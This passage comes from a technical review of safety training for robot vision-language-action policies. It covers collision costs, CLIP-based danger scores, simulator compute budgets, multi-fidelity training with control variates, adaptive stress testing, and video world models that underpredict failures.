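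Treating safe and unsafe situations separately seems to help. On TurtleBot-Nav, the full method reached 54% success with a cost of 6.9, compared with 33% and 7.8 when the same safety network was used as an ordinary penalty. The benefit of the image ratings is less clear. When Tayal and Nambi replaced them with a plain collision signal, success on TurtleBot-Nav fell to 31%, but the cost also fell, to 2.8. On Fetch, the collision signal raised success from 49% to 60% but also raised the cost.

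The ratings also predicted collisions poorly. Among TurtleBot images taken before contact, they ranked a dangerous image as riskier than a safe one only about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Tayal and Nambi add that the safety network can learn only about situations the robot has visited, which is a problem when unsafe events are very rare.

### Measuring whether a warning comes before the crash

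If a simulator penalizes a robot only on contact, the robot gets no direct signal that it is approaching danger. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, tested whether a vision-language model could provide one. They used CLIP, a 2021 model that scores how well an image matches a caption, with captions such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier". The driving policy was a small network that received no images, so the experiment tested a training signal rather than a VLA model.

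Training used CLIP's scores to give a small bonus for images that matched captions about safe driving and to adjust the penalty for collisions. The penalty adjustment used the scores for captions about danger, averaged over each 20,000-step training round.

In MetaDrive, a driving simulator, the share of episodes with a cost above four times the limit fell from 31.6% to 19.4% in the densest traffic but rose from 14.0% to 32.7% in the lightest. There was no clear change in medium traffic or in a separate obstacle-avoidance task.

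Tetteh and Fleming tested whether a danger score gives advance warning of collisions on a simulated race track with 200 barriers. They recorded 180 episodes from each of two policies, one trained with CLIP and one without. For every step without contact, they checked whether the car hit something within the next 1, 3, 5, 10, 20 or 40 steps, up to 1.6 seconds ahead. They calculated the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen step before contact has a higher score than a randomly chosen step with no contact in that window. A score that gives warning should have an AUC above 0.5.

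All 96 values were below 0.5, ranging from 0.149 to 0.497. They covered four scores derived from CLIP, with and without an adjustment for differences between episodes. Counting the steps since the start of the episode gave values of 0.512 to 0.614.

An AUC below 0.5 can still be informative for a safe-driving score, which should fall before a crash. That score did fall, but so did the danger score, and adjusting for differences between episodes moved the AUCs closer to 0.5. Stronger evidence against the danger score as a warning is that its correlation with cost was almost the same whether the cost came 10 steps earlier or 20 steps later, whereas a real warning would be strongest shortly before the crash. CLIP was better at recognising crashes in progress than at predicting them. A measure based on its scores detected ongoing contact with an AUC of about 0.8, though it was tested on the same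 images used to fit it.

Averaging over a whole training round discards the order of events, so even a perfect warning could not have helped adjust the penalty. The averaged danger score also barely changed the size of the penalty, so it can't explain the improvement in dense traffic.

Some of that improvement may come from the CLIP-trained policy driving less. In dense traffic, 28.6% of its episodes had no cost and very little reward, compared with 5.2% for the ordinary policy. On the race track, no policy completed any of the seven stages in 1,000 test episodes, and average cost rose almost in step with the distance travelled.

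The study doesn't show whether trained agents can foresee hazards. It measured CLIP's scores rather than how early the car braked, and it didn't measure warning time in MetaDrive, where the accident rate fell. A newer vision-language model might also give better warnings. A direct test would compare when the agent slows down or changes course with and without the hazard.

SafeVLA's blind-spot results offer some indirect evidence that robots trained with safety costs can remember where an obstacle was and act before contact. A robot has to do both to avoid an obstacle that has left the camera's view. SafeVLA had 71% fewer collisions with such obstacles than FLaRe, although keeping farther away from all furniture could have the same effect.

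### Where the time goes with a large model

The simulator often takes up more of the training time than the model, even when the model has billions of parameters. *RL-VLA³* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that π0.5 takes 9 seconds to produce a batch of 640 actions in ManiSkill, and the simulator then takes 22 seconds, or 71% of the total, to compute the results. How much a faster simulator would help depends on whether the two run one after the other or at the same time. If they run one after the other, a simulator ten times faster would speed up the batch 2.8 times, and one that took no time would speed it up only 3.4 times (Amdahl's law). If they run at the same time on separate GPUs, the batch takes as long as the slower of the two, about 22 seconds, and speeding up the simulator helps until it is about 2.4 times faster. After that, the model's 9 seconds become the limit, though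 the designer could move some of the simulator's GPUs to the model. Updating the model adds time that a faster simulator wouldn't reduce.

In *RLinf-VLA*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025) ran the simulation and the model's action generation at the same time in ManiSkill by alternating between groups of scenes, as in RLinf's OmniGibson work. This made training 1.61 to 1.88 times faster. Sun and colleagues ran the model's updates in parallel too, and raised throughput by up to 85%.

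The share of time spent on rendering varies a lot between simulators. In evaluation runs, which involve no learning, *RoboScope Kit* (2026) found that rendering took 43.5% of the time on RoboTwin, a benchmark for two-armed robots, but only 3% on LIBERO, another manipulation benchmark. On RoboTwin, the model chose 16 actions at a time and used only one image in 16. Skipping the unused images could make these runs up to about 1.7 times faster without changing the physics.

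After RLinf removed similar waste from OmniGibson, the simulator took only about a third of the time for each step, so speeding it up further could make data collection at most about 1.5 times faster.

Choosing more actions at once also cuts the time spent waiting for the model, by nearly fourfold on one set of tasks in *When to Switch* (2026). In the ManiSkill example, the same saving would shorten a turn-by-turn batch by less than a quarter, because the simulator takes most of the time. The robot would also act for longer between images.

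Using a vision-language model to judge safety also slows training. In the obstacle-avoidance task, which otherwise needed no images, rendering and CLIP scoring cut Tetteh and Fleming's training speed from 162 steps per second to 36.

Safety training for VLA models is slow even without a rich simulator. Tayal and Nambi's training times work out to about 83 steps per second on Safety-CHORES Nav and 174 on Franka-Reach, each on eight B200 GPUs. Model size evidently wasn't the main reason for the difference, since Safety-CHORES Nav used the small SPOC policy and Franka-Reach used OpenVLA-OFT, which is built on a seven-billion-parameter model. AI2-THOR's detailed houses and two cameras probably took up much of the time on Safety-CHORES Nav.

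Eight copies of OmniGibson, each running at 24 steps per second, would produce 192 steps per second, not counting the time needed to run and update the policy. Simulating water might therefore slow this kind of training relatively little.

### What the costs leave out

All five costs in Safety-CHORES depend on contact or on an object being disturbed. In ShieldVLA's TurtleBot task, the cost is the number of steps the robot spends inside the obstacle's outline, without any physical collision. *SafeDojo* (2026) uses collision risks predicted by a learned video model. *VLSA* (2025), which adds a safety layer to an already trained model instead of retraining it, measures safety as obstacle avoidance.

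Fire, liquids and electricity seldom appear in these simulators. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), a benchmark for testing models, covers more of these hazards than most. Its 13 categories include excessive force and unsafe closeness to heat, and its scenes include hot cookware and live appliances. A simple rule can check for closeness to heat, so this category doesn't require a high-fidelity simulator.

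Collisions are a good hazard to start with, partly because current policies cause them often. FLaRe averaged about 12 violations per episode on ObjNav. The physics engine already records contacts, so measuring them takes little extra computation and no human labelling. Frequent collisions also give the algorithm many penalties to learn from, and Zhang and colleagues found that penalties usually fell below the limit within about a million steps. Avoiding collisions also prevents some other accidents, such as bumping into a counter and knocking a kettle off it.

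Simulated accident counts don't show which accidents would be most common or most serious in real homes. Safety-CHORES gives the same penalty for bumping into a door in a tight corner as for touching a gas canister. Zhang and colleagues chose equal penalties for simplicity and suggest weighting them by severity in future. Weighting would still miss harms that carry no penalty, since a robot could leave a burner on or pour water into a power strip without colliding with anything.

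Penalising all contact with dangerous equipment also teaches a robot to avoid the equipment rather than use it carefully. A robot that cooks has to touch the stove, and needs to learn to move the towel before lighting the burner. A simulator could probably penalise this hazard using a simple temperature rule like the one in older versions of AI2-THOR, but it would need to simulate water to penalise wetting the power strip.

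## Combining fast simulators, rich simulators and learned world models

A household robot spends only part of its time near water, so a designer who needs fluid simulation for one hazard doesn't have to run it at every training step. The robot can switch between a fast simulator and a rich one during training. Many fast runs can make an average from a few slow, detailed runs more precise, or an automated search can find failures in the fast simulator and then confirm them in the rich one. Some researchers instead replace the physics engine with a neural network that predicts video.

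### Moving up and down a chain of simulators

The simplest combination is to train in the fast simulator until the robot stops improving, then continue in the rich one. The fast simulator supplies the many steps needed to learn reaching and lifting, and the rich one adds water. Deciding when to switch is harder. In *Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Fidelity Simulators*, Cutler, Walsh and How (2014) derived a rule for switching that also lets the learner return to a lower-fidelity simulator.

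They arrange the simulators in a chain, from the cheapest to the real robot. At each level, the learner records what each action does in each situation, and counts the outcome as known after enough tries. Two conditions decide where it trains:

- It moves up after m steps in a row whose outcomes it already knows.
- It moves down if it has just learned something new and the action it now prefers is still unexplored in the simulator below.

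The waiting period is

m = 1/(1 − γ) × ln( 4R ÷ (ε(1 − γ)) )

where γ is the discount factor, R the largest reward per step and ε the error tolerance. With γ = 0.95, R = 1 and ε = 0.1, the learner moves up after about 134 familiar steps.

Information passes in both directions between the fast and rich simulators. An action's value in the fast simulator sets an upper limit on the value the learner expects from it in the rich one, so the learner doesn't retry actions that already looked poor. Results from the rich simulator replace the fast simulator's predictions, and the learner makes a new plan.

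Cutler and colleagues tested this in a small grid world with a puddle that the agent should avoid. The simplest version had no puddle, the second had a puddle with a gap in it, and the third had the full puddle. The agent first learned to take a shortcut through the gap. When it found water there in the full version, it returned to the second version with this knowledge and looked for a way around. It needed fewer than half as many steps in the full version as a method that could only move from simpler versions to fuller ones.

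They also raced a small remote-controlled car. The simplest simulator assumed that the car followed every command perfectly, and the next one modelled wheel slip. The method needed 35% fewer samples from the real car than one-way transfer, averaged over three runs, and both methods reached lap times of just under 3.7 seconds.

In the kitchen, a fast simulator that doesn't model water would make pouring beside a power strip look harmless. The rich simulator would reveal the danger, and the robot could then return to the fast one to practise moving the strip first. This fits the method's main assumption that the fast simulator may overestimate an action's value but must not underestimate it by more than a known amount. A crude safety rule can violate that assumption. If the fast simulator penalises every pour within 30 centimetres of the strip, the robot may never try a careful pour at 20 centimetres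 in the rich one.

The rule can miss rare hazards. In one of the car experiments, an outcome counted as known after three tries, but a hazard present in one episode out of 10,000 would almost certainly not appear in them, so the designer would still have to place the strip deliberately. A large neural network also has no table of known situations, so a modern version would need some other measure of what the policy has learned.

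A fast simulator may also be accurate for one part of a task and poor for another. Agrawal and McComb (2024), in *Adaptive Learning of Design Strategies over Non-Hierarchical Multi-Fidelity Models via Policy Alignment*, therefore train a separate policy for each simulator. At each step, they compare the actions the policies would choose, and mostly use a fast simulator where its policy agrees with the rich simulator's. They tested this on designing an eight-rotor drone, not on robot control. A robot learning to pour this way might train in the fast simulator to reach for the jug and in the rich one to tilt it.

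### Correcting a few costly runs with many cheap ones

Suppose that 100 pours in a rich simulator have an average cost of 3.0. The designer repeats them in a fast simulator from the same starting positions and gets an average of 2.4. Another 10,000 pours in the fast simulator, from freshly drawn positions, average 2.0. The original 100 positions were evidently harder than usual, which probably raised the costly average too. The following estimate corrects for this:

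estimate = H + c × (L_paired − L_many)

H is the average from the rich-simulator runs, L_paired is the average from the fast-simulator runs paired with them, and L_many is the average from the additional fast-simulator runs. With c = −1, the estimate is 3.0 − (2.4 − 2.0) = 2.6. The fast simulator's average of 2.0 may be wrong, but this doesn't bias the estimate, because both fast-simulator averages contain the same error and the subtraction cancels it.

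Statisticians call the correction a control variate. Khairy and Balaprakash (2022), in *Multifidelity Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates*, go through the algebra. If there are so many cheap runs that L_many is almost exact, the variance of a single corrected run is

Var(H) + 2c Cov(H, L) + c² Var(L)

where H and L now stand for the results of one pair of runs. This is smallest when c = −Cov(H, L) ÷ Var(L). Substituting that value gives

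smallest variance = (1 − ρ²) × Var(H)

where ρ is the correlation between the paired results. With n costly runs and a limited number m of further cheap runs, the same coefficient gives an estimate whose variance is Var(H) × [(1 − ρ²)/n + ρ²/m]. The second term becomes negligible as m grows.

| Correlation | Variance that remains | Each costly run is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 91% | 1.1 runs |
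| 0.6 | 64% | 1.6 runs |
| 0.9 | 19% | 5.3 runs |
| 0.99 | 2% | 50 runs |

Khairy and Balaprakash contrast using a control variate with the approach of Cutler and colleagues, which needs a known limit on how far the simulators' values can differ. A control variate needs only correlation between the simulators, and the designer doesn't have to know beforehand how strong that correlation is.

### Training with paired runs

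*A Multi-Fidelity Control Variate Approach for Policy Gradient Estimation* (Liu, Neary and colleagues, 2025) applies the correction to policy gradients, the estimates that determine how each update changes the policy. The method pairs each high-fidelity run with a low-fidelity run that starts in the same state and uses the same random numbers to choose actions. The paired runs can still diverge because the physics differs. Under standard assumptions, the policy converges to a local optimum for the high-fidelity environment even if the low-fidelity one is badly wrong, and it converges faster when the paired runs are more strongly correlated.

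They tested the method on simulated robots with 20 random seeds per setting. It was the only method tested that consistently improved on training with high-fidelity data alone when the two environments differed mildly or moderately and the low-fidelity data wasn't harmful. Methods that learned more directly from low-fidelity data sometimes did better, but they failed much more severely when that data was misleading. The correction worked even when the low-fidelity environment's reward was the negative of the high-fidelity one, because only the square of the correlation matters.

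These experiments used REINFORCE, a simple learning algorithm. An early attempt to use PPO instead did not reliably improve on PPO without low-fidelity data, and sometimes did worse. Liu, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Fidelity Policy Gradients Stabilize Data-Scarce Reinforcement Learning*, identified two causes. Long paired runs drift apart, which weakens their correlation, and a coefficient estimated from too few pairs can add noise instead of removing it. Their version resets each low-fidelity run to the paired high-fidelity run's recorded state at the start of every short rollout. It applies the correction only when the measured correlation is distinguishable from zero and the correction reduces the variance of the sample. In tests without these checks, the correction increased the variance in most updates, sometimes more than a thousandfold.

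For the main experiments, Liu and colleagues built two versions of the same walking tasks in Isaac Lab. The fast version had simpler collision shapes, longer physics steps and fewer solver passes. The detailed version needed more compute and ran in only 8 to 512 copies, compared with Isaac Lab's usual 4,096. On the hardest task, a humanoid on rough ground, the method matched ordinary PPO trained on 16 times as much data from the detailed version at the three smallest data budgets. Across four tasks and four budgets, it beat PPO trained only on data from the detailed version in 14 of 16 settings and was never distinguishably worse. But when policies transferred easily from the fast version, mixing the two kinds of data gave larger gains.

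They then trained a real Franka arm to pick up a cube, with ManiSkill as the fast simulator. Each training run made 80 updates with four real episodes per update, or 320 real episodes in total. The success rate rose from 40.0% to 91.7%, compared with 55.0% after training on the real episodes alone. The 91.7% and 55.0% rates each come from 60 test episodes across three training runs, and the 40.0% rate comes from 40 episodes with the initial policy that all runs shared.

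On the arm, they measured a correlation of about 0.17 between individual steps but 0.6 between whole episodes, because the robot grasped the cube at different moments in simulation and in reality. According to the formula, a correlation of 0.17 removes 3% of the variance, while 0.6 removes 36%.

The resets can also bias the correction. The paired low-fidelity runs keep returning to states from the high-fidelity environment, while the additional low-fidelity runs evolve freely, so their averages may differ even with unlimited data. Liu and colleagues leave this problem open.

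Cheap runs also take some computation, so a second version of the method decides how many to use. The best number of cheap runs for each costly run, including the paired one, is

√( cost ratio × ρ² ÷ (1 − ρ²) )

or 1 if the result is smaller. If a costly run takes ten times as much computation as a cheap one, a correlation of 0.9 justifies about 6.5 cheap runs for each costly one. At a correlation of 0.3, the formula gives slightly less than 1, so the cheap simulator isn't worth using.

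### A hazard that the cheap simulator lacks

If the fast simulator does not model water, the penalty for wetting the power strip is zero in every fast run. Both averages from the fast simulator are then zero, and so is the correction. A constant has zero covariance with any other variable, so no number of extra fast runs would make the estimate of this hazard more precise.

Runs in the fast simulator can still help with the rest of the task, which can hide the problem. If the designer combines the reward and the hazard cost in one number, the two simulators' results may correlate well simply because reaching for the jug works the same way in both. Measuring the correlation separately for the hazard cost would be safer.

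A crude substitute for water can restore some correlation. Suppose the fast simulator flags every pour that tilts the jug too far near the strip. If the flagged pours include all those that would wet the strip, then

ρ² = p(1 − q) ÷ (q(1 − p))

where p is the share of pours that wet the strip and q is the share that the rule flags. If 2% of pours wet the strip and the rule flags 20%, the correction removes only 8% of the variance. A sharper rule that flags 4% would remove 49%.

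Using a crude rule in this correction is better than making it a penalty, which would discourage careful pours. The rule's false alarms then make the estimate less precise but don't change the robot's objective. The compute-heavy runs still need to include some wet strips, because otherwise the designer can't estimate the correlation. If the hazard is rare, the designer again has to place the strips deliberately and correct for their higher frequency.

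### Finding failures cheaply and confirming them

Adaptive stress testing treats the surroundings of a robot or car as an opponent and searches for the most likely sequence of events that leads to a failure. At each step, the opponent's reward is the logarithm of the probability of its move. These rewards add up to the logarithm of the whole sequence's probability, so the highest-scoring failure is the most likely one.

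Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, run this search in a fast simulator first. They then start the high-fidelity simulator ten steps before the end of a failure found in the fast one, so only a short search is needed. Each time they find a failure, they move the starting point four steps earlier, until the search covers the whole sequence. The opponent can depart from the original sequence, so a failure that doesn't carry over exactly can still lead to a similar one that occurs in the high-fidelity simulator.

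Their test case was a car approaching a pedestrian at a crossing. The table gives the number of simulation steps needed to find a collision:

| What the cheap simulator simplified | Cheap steps | Costly steps, searching directly | Costly steps, after the cheap search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer time steps | 25,600 | 44,800 | 19,760 (44%) |
| Rounded positions and speeds | 57,200 | 46,800 | 13,320 (28%) |
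| No filtering of sensor noise | 112,000 | 44,800 | 18,600 (42%) |
| No simulated lidar | 100,000 | 135,000 | 6,330 (5%) |

In the first three cases, reusing the neural network from the search in the fast simulator further reduced the steps needed in the slower one, to between 6% and 34% of the number a direct search needed. But in some other trials, searches with the reused network found no failure, while searches with a new network did.

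The total number of steps often rose, so the method saves time only if the low-fidelity steps are fast enough. In the third case, it saves time if a high-fidelity step takes at least 4.3 times as long as a low-fidelity one. NVIDIA's DriveSim, a detailed driving simulator, easily meets that condition. Finding a collision there took ten hours, even though it required only 4,060 steps.

Some failures in the fast simulator are false, meaning they result from its inaccuracy. Koren and colleagues reject a candidate after five consecutive starting points produce no failure in the high-fidelity simulator. This should rule out many false candidates near the end of the sequence, where checking them takes little computation. The researchers don't report how many candidates were false. They warn that some real failures may not occur in the fast simulator, so the search shouldn't be used to estimate the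 overall probability of failure.

Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026), in *SimFusion*, try to reduce both false and missed failures by predicting when two driving simulators will disagree. They first run a sample of scenarios in both simulators and train a classifier to predict whether the results will match. During the search, a scenario goes to the faster simulator only if the classifier predicts agreement with high confidence. This method found 2.1 times as many failures as a search that used only the slower simulator, with 31% fewer runs of that simulator. All of the failures were confirmed in the slower simulator. Choosing between the simulators at random didn't produce the same gains.

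The fast simulators in that study were only 1.8 to 4 times faster than the slow ones. The speed difference between kitchen simulators can be thousands of times larger, so using a fast one could save more time, but it may also leave out the hazard completely. A search in a fast simulator without water could look for runs where the jug tips over within a metre of the strip, and the rich simulator could then replay those runs to show where the water goes. The search would miss any spill that doesn't begin with a tipped jug, such as one from a glass the robot has overfilled.

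### Practising inside predicted video

A learned world model predicts what a robot's camera will see next, given recent images and the robot's planned actions. It learns from recorded episodes, so nobody has to write equations for liquids or cloth. Engineers can train a policy inside these predictions without the robot touching a real object.

*SafeDojo* uses this method to teach VLA models to avoid collisions. Its world model is based on Wan 2.2, a video generator with 14 billion parameters. Given the current image, the instruction and eight proposed actions, it generates the next eight frames, then repeats from the last frame it generated. One network scores each frame for task success. Another uses the actions and the world model's internal representation of the current scene to estimate the probability of hitting an obstacle during each action.

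The cost of an imagined episode is the average of its 16 highest collision probabilities, so a brief danger raises the cost even in a long, otherwise safe episode. The policy tries 16 action sequences in each situation, and the algorithm reinforces those that combine more progress with less cost than the rest of the group. The Lagrangian method adjusts the weight of the cost to keep the average cost below 0.2.

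The researchers compared SafeDojo with six other methods in simulation and on real Franka arms. All seven started from the same OpenVLA-OFT model, trained on collision-free demonstrations. In training, the obstacles were close to the target object. In a second simulated test, they were farther from it, in the robot's path.

| Method | Treatment of collisions | Safe success, obstacles near target | Safe success, obstacles in path | Real success | Real safe success |
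|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | Safe demonstrations only | 39.0% | 43.4% | 20% | 10% |
| AEGIS | Filters the policy's actions | 28.5% | 30.5% | 18% | 16% |
| PPO | No cost | 39.9% | 43.3% | 36% | 14% |
| SafeVLA | Cost from the simulator | 45.0% | 49.5% | 40% | 36% |
| WMPO | Video model, no cost | 44.9% | 46.1% | 52% | 18% |
| WoVR | Video model, no cost | 37.6% | 44.0% | 66% | 22% |
| SafeDojo | Video model, predicted cost | 53.3% | 49.6% | 76% | 70% |

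SafeDojo leads clearly when obstacles are near the target, but by only one episode in 800 when they are in the path. The real-robot results are much more striking, though they cover only ten trials on each of five tasks. WoVR completed 66% of those trials but touched the obstacle in most of them, so practising in a video model doesn't teach a robot to avoid obstacles unless the training also includes a cost. Part of SafeDojo's advantage over WoVR may come from training a separate policy for each simulated task, while WoVR trained one for each group of four.

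The video predictions contributed little to detecting collisions directly. On one task, SafeDojo achieved 48% safe success using the present scene and planned actions. Adding predicted future states raised safe success to 50% but lowered overall success from 60% to 58%. Using predicted states alone gave 36% safe success. The video model was still needed to generate the policy's practice episodes.

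A video model of this size is not a fast simulator. Policy training used 32 A800 GPUs. Small errors can also build up as the model predicts from its own output. Its main safety advantage is that it reuses old accidents. SafeDojo learned from 750 recorded collisions per group of tasks and needed no new ones while training the policy. By comparison, one SafeVLA run had 4,282 unsafe episodes.

### Testing policies in generated scenes

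Video models can also test a finished policy in situations that would be dangerous to stage. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) describes using Google's video generator Veo to look for unsafe behaviour in robot policies. The researchers edited images of a tabletop to add hazards and had Veo predict what the robot would do. In one scene, a person's hand was near a red block and the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!" The predicted robot touched the hand. The real robot also behaved unsafely when the researchers recreated such scenes with props.

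This is good evidence that a video model can show where a policy will move its arm, but weaker evidence that it can predict physical consequences, because the tester can recognise the danger as soon as the gripper reaches the hand. Testing the pouring robot would also require the model to predict where the water goes.

Ordinary predictions may miss an unlikely accident. *StressDream* (2026) steers a video model towards a failure that the tester describes in words, then favours actions that remain safe even in these pessimistic predictions. It resembles adaptive stress testing with a video generator as the simulator. However, the generator may show accidents that real physics wouldn't allow, which could make a robot too cautious.

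### Can a model that has seen few accidents predict one?

*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) describes existing robot datasets as heavily biased towards successful demonstrations. A model trained on them can learn that a successful grasp usually follows when a hand reaches for an object, whatever the fingers do. In an example from *MiraBench* (2026), researchers gave Wan 2.2, the generator that SafeDojo builds on, a description of a robot trying and failing to lift a milk carton, but the resulting video showed the robot lifting it cleanly.

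Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, measured this optimism. They altered the actions in successful demonstrations, for example by loosening the grip or releasing an object early, and ran the altered versions to see which failed. A published world model predicted success for about 80% of 484 failed attempts at one group of simulated tasks. It was no better than chance at telling failed attempts from successful ones. Further training on ordinary data didn't help.

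Training on the altered episodes lowered predicted success on failed attempts to between 30% and 43% across four training runs. On a real arm, success-like predictions fell from 90% to 33%. The model also learned much more from failures made by altering a successful attempt than from the same number of failures from a policy's own attempts, probably because the altered episodes showed different actions from the same starting point.

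The repair was incomplete. In the main comparison, the share of successful attempts that the model wrongly predicted would fail rose from 31% to 38%. The improvement carried over partly to two other groups of tasks but not to a third group of longer tasks, where the model predicted failure for 99% of successful attempts. Counting only missed failures would make the model look good on those tasks, but a robot relying on it would hardly ever act.

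These were fumbled grasps and dropped objects, which are far more common than household accidents. A model trained without any examples of water reaching a power strip has even less relevant data to predict from. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey, identifies the limits of the training data as a core problem for rare and safety-critical situations. The model may have learned from other videos how water spreads, but it can't learn from appearance alone whether the strip is live.

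One remedy is to generate the accidents that the training data lacks. Half of SafeDojo's training data consisted of simulated collisions. *WAtcher* (2026) trains a policy's own video model to anticipate both contact and objects losing their support, using automatically generated and labeled hazards. A model trained on so many accidents may overestimate how common they are, as with deliberately placed power strips.

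A rich simulator such as OmniGibson could supply the spills. At 24 steps per second, it would take about nine hours to produce 1,500 episodes of 500 steps each, half of them with a spill, if researchers could make the robot spill on cue. A video model trained on these episodes could then generate more for practice. But it would also learn OmniGibson's mistakes, such as a towel that keeps burning when the robot pours water on it.
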